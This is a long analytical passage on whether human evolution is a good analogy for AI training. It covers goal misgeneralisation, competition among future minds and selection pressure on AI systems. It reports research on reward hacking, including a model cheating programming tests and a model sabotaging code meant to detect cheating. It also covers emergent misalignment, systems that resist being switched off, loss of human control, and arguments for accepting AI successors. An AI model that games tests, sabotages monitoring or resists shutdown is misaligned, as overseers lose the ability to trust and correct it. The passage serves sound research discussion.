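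Hubinger and colleagues think a network that searches may not search for ways to meet the training objective, partly because tracing every action back to that objective takes so much work. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. This resembles Robson and Samuelson's explanation of why selection gave people tastes. Hubinger and colleagues call the case of evolution no more than "an evocative analogy", and their argument does not depend on it.

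Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the evolution analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use evolution to warn that repeatedly selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way may not produce friendly AIs. They conclude that an AI much more intelligent than people would pursue goals that leave no room for us.

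### What people do when they can choose

Many people want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't mean they want to spread their genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that hardly any tyrant has used his power to father thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, leaves her personality unchanged and makes her immune to disease. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about the genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, and almost nobody would. These are guesses about imaginary choices,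 but they are hard to doubt.

Birth rates are more complicated evidence. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the world average fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to about 2.25 in 2024, and more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady. The fall took little more than one generation, which is far too fast for genetic change, so new conditions must have caused it. But women today don't have fewer surviving children than women did for most of prehistory. The human population barely grew then, so the average woman must have had little more than two children who lived to have children of their own, and the worldwide average is about the same now. The evidence for step 3 is that people could now raise more children than their ancestors could, but few try to.

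The book also uses the example of sweet food. A taste for sugar once led people to calories, but many now drink sucralose, which is intensely sweet and supplies almost none. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that overeating harms health and fertility in rich countries, so sucralose may increase reproductive fitness. That may be true, but people don't choose diet drinks in order to have more children. They can now satisfy the taste for sweetness without getting calories, and whether this raises or lowers fitness depends on how much food there is.

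*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects step 1. In a cold climate, for example, selection favours thick fur, and fitness measures how strongly it does so, but nothing selects for fitness in general. People have kept wanting sex and company through enormous changes in how they live, so on this view evolution is weak evidence that trained traits last. This is right about selection, but it doesn't remove the problem, because developers too can reward only particular behaviour in particular settings and have to hope that the larger aim comes with it.

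### Are eight billion people a failure?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, treats the same history as a success. There are over 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 wild chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. He says reproductive success is what matters, whether or not anybody is thinking about genes. He also argues that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs, and we don't.

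Commenters on the essay replied that Cannell had used the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. A gene that increased the population at its carriers' expense would disappear, while one that harmed the whole species could spread, as Hamilton's mutant Y chromosome does. Cannell answered that selection among larger groups protects species against such genes, and that his argument works with any measure by which humans have not failed.

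The commenters are right about selection, and Cannell is right that humans have not failed so far. But the population grew because people wanted food, medicine and living children, and became better at getting them. Growth was a by-product of those wants and will last only while they keep producing it. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion and then decline. Another commenter preferred to measure success by total body mass. Cattle outweigh humans because people breed them for food, so a species can score very well on that measure without getting anything it wants.

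The absence of ruins left by other species is also weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species has ever built a city, so the record contains no other cases, whether they turned out well or badly.

Cannell also expects selection to correct the problem, because genes that make people want children for their own sake will spread if other drives fail. This could happen quickly. If women in 1 per cent of the population have four children each and pass the preference on perfectly, while all other women have 1.6, the first group makes up half the population after five generations. Parents pass on real preferences much less reliably, and one commenter thought that high birth rates are mostly a matter of culture, which outsiders can influence. Five generations is more than a century. If a system turned out to have the wrong goal, its developer could retrain it much sooner, but only if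 the developer still controlled it.

### Genomes, brains and parameters

The comparison between selection and training, step 4, has drawn the most detailed objections. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that selection shaped a brain that learns and the signals that reward it. Each person's values then form over a lifetime, so selection never shaped adult values directly. Modern people are new copies of the learner that grew up on different experience (separate "training runs", in Pope's words), not ancestral people in a new setting. On this view, human history doesn't show how a system that has finished training behaves when its circumstances change.

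That fairly describes people who grew up with modern contraception, but not everyone. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. They didn't need to be retrained, because the pill gave them a better way to get what they already wanted.

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, much as human abilities did. He attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution makes one. For most of history, what each person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulated some 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers have no similar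 source of unused learning to draw on, because they already spend most of their computing power on training the learner itself. One well-known method with an inner and an outer learning loop gave the inner loop only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one.

This is a good explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly. Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate if AI systems do AI research, but thinks the acceleration would be less abrupt and that developers could experiment along the way. He listed eight methods for making models behave well and eleven recent technical advances, and expected no pair of them to clash badly. He urged people to test this prediction.

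*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to dog breeding, because developers choose both the environment and the reward. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay presents this as somewhat reassuring, but notes that a superintelligent dog might replace us with better owners. It also argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter after every example, while a breeder must wait for useful variation to appear. Still, choosing the reward doesn't guarantee the intended result. Breeding meat chickens for fast growth, for example, also produced lameness.

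The essay argues that no ancestral human could have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues treated this as one reason people ended up with simpler goals, and they noted that machine learning differs in this respect. Current language models can give a good explanation of what their developers want, so they could in principle aim at it. But understanding a goal is not enough to make an agent pursue it, since many evolutionary biologists understand fitness and still use contraception.

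Yudkowsky and Soares think some of the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they point out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. That is too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection had to use simple tricks, such as making people really care about their friends. A large language model has far more room. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome, so the model can store a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly.

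This argument is ingenious but speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biologists have only guesses about how human kindness evolved, and that gradient descent also has some preference for simple solutions. They also count both the similarities and the differences between evolution and training against AI, which is a little awkward.

Pope notes that evolution never intervenes when a person is learning the wrong thing, whereas developers constantly test and correct their systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the same *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction produces good behaviour in typical conditions, just as prehistoric people passed on their genes well in typical conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think unusual conditions are more revealing, and most of their examples come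 from 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions in long conversations, although it would call this harmful if asked.

*Alignment will happen by default* draws the opposite conclusion from models of the same period. Developers have applied more and more training pressure, and it describes the resulting models as really nice and somewhat naive. Both conclusions are consistent with a system that is helpful on most days. To distinguish between them, researchers have to deliberately change the conditions and see what the system does.

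### Coins, keys and multiple-choice questions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, often ignoring the coin on the way. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue an unintended goal.

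A second game from the same work is closer to the human case. The agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In a version with plenty of keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it did not need.

These agents were small, and the researchers deliberately created the ambiguity. They also found they could easily reduce it by putting the coin somewhere else in about 2 per cent of the training levels, which made the agent much less likely to miss the coin.

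In realistic training, the revealing cases may be rarer than that. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.01 per cent of its average score, so training on the average does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For this agent, those are the levels where the coin is out of place, so they keep coming up in training. An idealised version of the method provably prevents the problem. Existing versions reduce it, and the more advanced ones reduce it further, but they still sometimes fail.

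An evaluator can create the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with an evaluator marking its answers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would say" earn identical marks. The two goals lead to different answers only later, on code that fools the evaluator. The paper proves that training with this kind of ambiguity may result in goal misgeneralisation, but this does not imply that it usually will.

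Language models show similar effects. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models' explanations then supported A on new questions without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) built the pattern into training. The model learned to choose answers by their position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data it had never trained on.

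Two studies from 2025 found that the effects of training can spread in a way the red-door example would not lead anyone to expect. In one, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

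Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat the scorer on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the other misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

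Researchers in both studies designed the conditions to bring out the problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary products. The studies do show that models trained to do the same things can turn out quite different, depending on what the training text implied about why they were doing them. Natural selection has no equivalent, because what anyone says about a gene doesn't affect whether it spreads.

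### What the analogy still adds

The experiments establish that training can produce unintended goals in systems whose training the researchers controlled, so human evolution is no longer needed to prove it. A developer also could not have predicted from human evolution that a few misplaced coins or one sentence about cheating would make so much difference.

Evolution is still of some use for thinking about the one situation that no experiment has covered, in which a system becomes far more capable than the people supervising it. Humans are the only known product of blind optimisation that came to understand the process and could defy it. One case can't show how likely such an outcome is, but it can suggest what to look for if the same mechanism is present in training. Pope is right to insist on this condition, but it doesn't support his conclusion that evolution provides no evidence at all.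 Both people and trained agents have acquired goals that were merely correlated with success in the past. But training has no close equivalent to the sudden gain humans made when knowledge that each generation had previously learned and lost began to accumulate. The human case is therefore better evidence for unintended goals than for a sudden leap in ability.

Human evolution doesn't help developers predict what goals a particular course of training will produce. Modern systems go through several stages of training, and researchers know little about how the order and content of the stages affect the result. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem. The study trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, giving at least 25,000 combinations of training and test,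 compared with one from evolution.

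## What competition would make of distant descendants

Human evolution is a poor guide to what one course of training will produce, but selection that continues for long enough may have more predictable results. The economist Robin Hanson thinks we can already predict that our distant descendants, whether biological or artificial, will want descendants of their own.

### A wish for descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson starts from the claim that selection favours creatures whose behaviour leaves them more descendants than their rivals in the long run. Suppose we describe such a creature as choosing whatever its beliefs imply will best serve its values. Its choices should then roughly match those of a creature with accurate beliefs and a wish for many descendants, at least in the environments where its ancestors evolved.

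Hanson makes this claim about beliefs and values together because selection acts on the choices they jointly produce. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a predator 2 per cent of the time, and being caught lowers an animal's fitness by 500 points. An animal that knows the odds and fears capture in proportion to that loss expects to lose 0.02 × 500 = 10 points by staying, so it runs whenever it would lose less than 10 by running. Another animal believes the odds are 20 per cent but minds capture only a tenth as much. It expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, so it behaves the same way and has the same fitness. But if the second animal learns the true odds, its expected loss falls to 1, and it will often stay when it should run. A mind that keeps improving its beliefs therefore needs values that work well with true beliefs.

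Hanson describes present human values as "a big mess of opaque habits and desires", but he predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they want more descendants. One general aim would guide them through unfamiliar conditions better than a collection of tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels's result supports this prediction, but only for minds that fully understand how actions affect reproduction. Tastes may remain useful until minds come close to that understanding.

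"More descendants" also has to mean a higher long-run growth rate rather than more expected offspring. Hanson treats how to weigh risks shared by a whole lineage as a detail, but the fate of the animals that all nested in the valley depended on it.

He predicts what distant descendants will want, but not how they will live. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour pleasing the mob. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour gaining influence over that government. Someone who knew only that they wanted more descendants could not tell whether they would be gentle or cruel.

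The argument holds only if there is variation, enough time and no lasting monopoly on power. A heritable preference that starts in one individual in a million and gives a 1 per cent advantage takes roughly 35,000 years to spread to half of a human population, but less than four years among programs that copy themselves daily.

Digital minds could prevent accidental variation almost completely. If a computer stores three copies of a file, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, and uses the majority value at each position, the chance of error falls to about three in a trillion. Selection could then act only on differences that existed at the start or that somebody introduced on purpose.

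Hanson sees stopping evolution as the only way to avoid the outcome he predicts. That would take a government strong enough to control a whole civilisation, and he thinks it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that the civilisation would slowly decay, and he does not think stopping evolution is worth attempting. In a later addition, he accepts that there may be several stable outcomes, including some where maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he doubts that anyone could keep conditions right for long.

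### Work without play

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what such competition might remove. He argued against the assumption that evolution, having produced us, will keep producing things we value. Our own history is biased evidence for that assumption, because anyone looking back must live where evolution produced intelligent observers.

He described two ways things could go wrong, both involving minds that run as software. In the first, a mind can replace parts of itself with standard modules that do the same work better, such as modules for arithmetic or negotiation. If every replacement makes the mind more productive, competition will favour replacing more and more of it. The result might be an economy of modules that builds and trades as before, but with nobody conscious in it. Whether this could happen depends on which kinds of processing are conscious,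 and nobody knows that.

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up everything that makes life enjoyable. Humour, music, dancing, games and idle conversation use time and energy. Bostrom suggested that these activities survived in humans partly as signals, because a person who has the time and energy to dance well is probably healthy and skilled. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by letting others inspect their code, this reason for dancing would disappear.

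Even a small taste for play could leave a lineage far behind over a long period. Suppose one lineage puts its whole surplus into growth and grows by 5 per cent a year, while another devotes a fifth of its surplus to music and conversation and grows by 4 per cent. If they start equal, the first is about 14,000 times as large after a thousand years. The second also grows enormously while there is room for both, but once there is no more room, it survives only if the first cannot or will not take what it has.

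Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an artificial intelligence that nobody could challenge. In the example, a singleton could cancel the first lineage's advantage by taxing away a fifth of its surplus each year. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable with many independent powers at the top, but says it could be good, bad or neutral. That is a serious drawback, because an authority strong enough to control evolution could also impose its mistakes on everybody, with no rival left to do better.

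### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) stated the worry in its most general form in *Meditations on Moloch*. The name comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for everything that is wrong with modern civilisation. Alexander asks, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" and answers that nobody does. He writes about the system as though it were a god to show how little it resembles an agent.

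One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm reduces every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But if one farmer switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. Every farmer has the same reason to switch his off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again. In general, whenever competitors can gain by sacrificing something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest must follow or fail.

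*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic because it seems to assume completely selfish people, and that making them only 95 per cent selfish could change the outcome. Suppose a farmer on the lake counts a dollar lost by someone else as 5 cents of his own. Switching off his filter saves him $300, costs him $1, and costs the other farms $999 in total, which he counts as about $50. He still switches it off, and would need to count other people's losses at about 30 per cent to leave it on. If the filter cost $40, 5 per cent would be enough. A little altruism may also help by making people willing to punish polluters.

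The farmers have an easier problem than Bostrom's playful lineage. They all prefer $700 to nothing, so they would all sign an enforceable agreement to run their filters. The lineage that invests everything has no reason to agree to a limit on growth, because it is winning by its own standard. Alexander's essay covers both problems, but better ways of making and enforcing agreements would solve only the farmers'. His remedy for both is a "Gardener", a powerful entity that optimises for human values. Like the gardener in Huxley's lecture, it would have to choose what to grow regardless of what would win the competition.

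### Competition that rewards cooperation

Competition also produced the values that Alexander wants to protect. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, develops this reply in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. Plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has displaced the rest. Millidge argues that this is because an organism that uses more energy for one ability has less for others, each additional improvement tends to bring a smaller benefit, and when a species becomes common, others benefit from specialising in exploiting it.

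Diversity is not the same as value, since there may be nothing good about being one kind of plankton rather than another. Millidge therefore relies more on cooperation. He thinks that affection and anger at cheats both arose because cooperation is advantageous, and that societies later turned these drives into abstract ideals such as justice and duty. On this view, when competition relaxes, values mostly drift at random, and seldom towards anything we would like better.

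Millidge lists conditions for this to happen again among AI systems. They must have roughly equal power, gain from working together, remember how others behaved, and be able to communicate. Power need not be perfectly equal. A system with 30 per cent of all power is stronger than any of seven rivals with 10 per cent each, but the seven can restrain it by acting together.

A less obvious condition is that the systems cannot calculate everything. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they cannot work out in every case whether a theft would benefit them. A mind that could work this out might cooperate just as often, but only after checking each time, and we would hardly call that honesty. Minds that can merge or read each other's thoughts might not need honesty.

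Millidge's argument is a good reason to expect many competing AI systems to cooperate with each other, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind to humans. If machines eventually do nearly all work better than people, humans may have little to offer them and little power to punish them. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to the AI society, but that would keep humans useful only if a brain still added something the machines lacked.

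### Why patient agents might keep their values

The lineage that plays every year falls behind, but it could postpone its play. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made this argument in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can expand just as fast until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start to use what they have gathered.

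The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. But a self-replicating probe already needs fuel, engines, factories and a vast store of knowledge, so the extra instructions might slow it by as little as one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, far less than the gap that chance differences in their routes would make.

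In an endless universe, even this tiny difference would eventually decide the contest. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance are moving away too fast for any probe to reach, so selection on speed has a limited time to act. Hanson agreed that the argument holds for agents who are patient enough, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding it in a human.

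The same reasoning applies to the two lineages above. If the playful one invests everything for a thousand years before it begins to play, it will be as large as its rival at that point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later called a general version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that an agent can copy any strategy that helps another agent with different values gain influence. To the extent that this is true, competition selects for patience and skill but not for particular final values. Hanson's prediction would then fail, because an agent that wanted music could be as fit as one that wanted descendants.

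### Where the copying fails

An agent can copy a rival's strategy without loss only if it keeps its own values while doing so. Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of the members who still hold a lineage's original values lose them. After a hundred generations, about 37 per cent of the lineage still holds them. If the lineage instead prevents this by diverting 1 per cent of its growth to checking its successors, every member keeps the values, but the lineage ends up only about 37 per cent as large as it would have been. Either way, nearly two thirds fewer members hold the original values than could have. This loss doesn't arise for a lineage whose members are satisfied with any descendants, whatever those descendants value.

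Better checking would reduce this loss. If the loss were 0.01 per cent a generation, the lineage would keep 99 per cent after a hundred generations. But checking may be hardest when a lineage changes fastest, because a new kind of mind is harder to predict than a copy of an old one. A lineage that takes such risks freely could gain a lead over one that waits to be sure.

The strategy itself may also conflict with the agent's values. If the fastest way to expand involves deceiving neighbours or running millions of suffering workers, an agent that objects to these things cannot copy the strategy and make up for the harm later. A strict enough utilitarian might accept the suffering for the sake of the outcome, but someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself would not accept the deception.

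Wasteful competitors create a different difficulty. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy makes the next probes 1 per cent faster. The Eudaimonians want to keep the galaxy for happy lives, while the Locusts have no other use for it. Over 10 billion light years, the faster probes would gain a lead of 100 million light years, about a thousand times the width of the Milky Way. The Eudaimonians cannot bargain for a slower race, because the Locusts like racing. Shulman thought that waste would bring less benefit as the universe filled up, but nobody knows how much faster burning a galaxy would make the probes.

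Finally, the race has to end before the Eudaimonians can enjoy what they have. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, they can stop expanding. If attack is easier, they must keep spending on weapons for as long as the Locusts do, and they may never get to live happy lives.

An agent's competitive success does not depend on its values if it can easily pass on its aims, does not object to the methods that win, and can safely keep what it has gained. Today's competition meets none of these conditions well. Parents cannot copy their values into their children, and a company that leaves the market cannot expect to keep its share. Advanced software might meet the first condition, but that would not guarantee the other two.

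### Has cultural selection stopped working?

Hanson's prediction about distant descendants assumes that selection stays strong. He has more recently argued that selection on human culture has become weak, and that this should worry us. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for the speed. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and their environment changed slowly. War, famine or disease often destroyed a culture that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours took its place.

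Since then, Hanson argues, all the conditions have worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures merged into a few hundred nations and then into something close to a single culture among the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Activists, whom we celebrate as heroes, change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. In 1975 Campbell similarly doubted that selection among modern nations could work, because he thought they were too few and too large.

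Hanson thinks this applies to norms that a whole society shares, but not to technology or business methods, which individuals and firms can easily vary and which still improve quickly. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* sets out his analogy with biology, in which selection between species contributes more to adaptation than selection within them. With one world culture, there is little left to select between. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that people now refuse to follow rituals without a reason and prefer to be guided by abstract goals. They choose their methods carefully but inherit the goals from their culture, so a mistake in a goal presumably affects everything they do to pursue it.

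Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then inherit the world. He says these groups double every twenty years. At that rate, the 400,000 or so Amish would reach 8 billion in under 300 years. This calculation assumes that their children keep staying in the community. If half of the children who now stay were to leave, growth would nearly stop.

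The prediction about innovation is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson and largely agrees with him, calls it the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which a shrinking population produces fewer ideas, but Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. The essay also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and think that universities and research institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt looks pessimistic given how fast AI systems have improved.

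A custom can reduce fertility without being bad. Hanson thinks that wealth is returning us to the ways of our foraging ancestors, with more travel, leisure and democracy, and less war and domination. Most people would welcome many of these changes. He replies that lineages with maladaptive customs disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through a lineage should want it to last. That is a good reason to care about survival, but not to accept whatever survival requires. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that we want to save our culture for the sake of customs that selection would remove, but keeping those customs may put the culture at risk.

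Hanson has no attractive remedy. Dividing the world into many isolated cultures would restore variety but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection but cause great suffering. In the terms of *On Evolved Values*, we already have a weak and accidental version of the world order that he thought could stop evolution, but it has no authority that could keep it in place.

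### Would it be good if they replaced us?

Some people would accept successors quite unlike us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our offspring. He expected them to surpass us and thought we should be content to let them take over, as parents eventually make way for their children.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that we should prepare for such a change rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single body that decides how the world should be run, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton also regards the change as a great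 step in the history of the universe, from things that reproduce without understanding how they work to things that somebody designs.

The last two of Sutton's four reasons are predictions about competition. The first assumes there is no singleton, and it supports those predictions only while that remains true. Even if Sutton is right about all four, a result can be inevitable without being good. By Moore's test, we can still ask whether the winners are worth having. Bostrom's unconscious economy shows why we should, since it could outcompete us completely and yet contain no one who benefits.

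Moravec and Sutton can say that intelligence and knowledge are valuable in themselves, and that more capable minds will have more of both. This is a stronger position than claiming that winning proves worth, because it gives a reason to welcome some successors and not others. But it makes their optimism depend on which traits competition would preserve. Intelligence would probably survive, since even a Locust has to build spaceships. Consciousness might survive if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. There is much less reason to expect concern for the weak to survive.

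Hanson also defends successors by accusing people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism unconvincing but thinks it points to "a real discomfort". Our medieval ancestors would have disliked many of our values, but few of us wish they could have stopped us from holding them. Someone who wants to set the values of all later generations should explain why our generation is the right one to choose them.

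But people can leave the future's values open without accepting whatever spreads fastest. Parents usually hope their children will disagree with them about some things, and they judge how their children turn out by more than the number of grandchildren. The people who changed medieval values could suffer, love their children and argue about how to live. A successor with those abilities might have a good claim to be our mind child even if its opinions appalled us, but one that had lost those abilities because they slowed it down would have a much weaker claim, however closely we could trace its descent from us.

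## Whether AI systems will be bred or will evolve on their own

Hanson and Bostrom wrote about distant descendants, but selection among AI systems may matter much sooner. Its results will depend largely on who, if anyone, controls copying. In *breeding*, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as they did when they bred spaniels from descendants of wolves. In *wild selection*, which produced the wolves, the environment selects and nobody controls reproduction.

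### Why selection might favour selfish systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection is likely to favour AI systems over people. His first premise is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Developers make many different systems and base new ones on the designs, data and training methods of old ones. Users adopt some systems more than others, so a system's fitness is how widely it spreads.

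He also holds that competition will weaken human control. He imagines a company whose AI system writes good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company stops checking the work, then tells the system to run the next campaign, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. A rival that kept checking everything would be slower and more expensive. Countries at war would feel this pressure more strongly. A government that is certain it will lose unless it gives its weapons more autonomy may accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them.

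Hendrycks's last premise is that selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that spread a system at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. If one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system only to avoid getting caught, the second system can do everything the first can, and more. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Kinship and reciprocity might lead AI systems to cooperate with each other, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people, who are not related to AI systems and may eventually have little to offer them.

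The first premise is almost certainly true, but it establishes very little because it also applies to web browsers. Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out mainly because of users' preferences. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises, which depend on each other because selfishness helps a system spread only if people can't or won't remove selfish systems.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

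In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which dog breeding also meets. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what will reproduce.

To describe the difference, they use the idea of a *Darwinian space* from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Each of its dimensions measures one way in which an evolving population can be more or less like the standard case. One dimension is how accurately parents' traits are copied, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on accident. An empire is a marginal case because it can outgrow its rivals but has no clear offspring. Most computer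 viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but have no source of new variation.

The table compares the standard case with AI development as Boudry and Friederich describe it.

| | Standard case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Undirected mutation and reshuffled genes | Mostly changes that engineers expect to help |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
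| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | By the environment | By developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if variation were random, people could still select for obedience.

However, a process that is less like the standard case is not necessarily safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI system might predict what code it needs to survive, then find and add it, just as bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from other species. This would be unusual by the standards of the table, and much faster than ordinary evolution.

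### Dogs, cats and aeroplanes

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are gentle as a result. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

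Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted the opposite. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

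The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Passengers die when their own aeroplane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. If an AI system mainly harms people who never bought it, its customers may go on buying it. Muir's hens became less violent because the farmer lost eggs whenever a hen died. Liability laws can similarly make AI companies lose money when their systems cause harm, but only when someone can trace the harm to the system.

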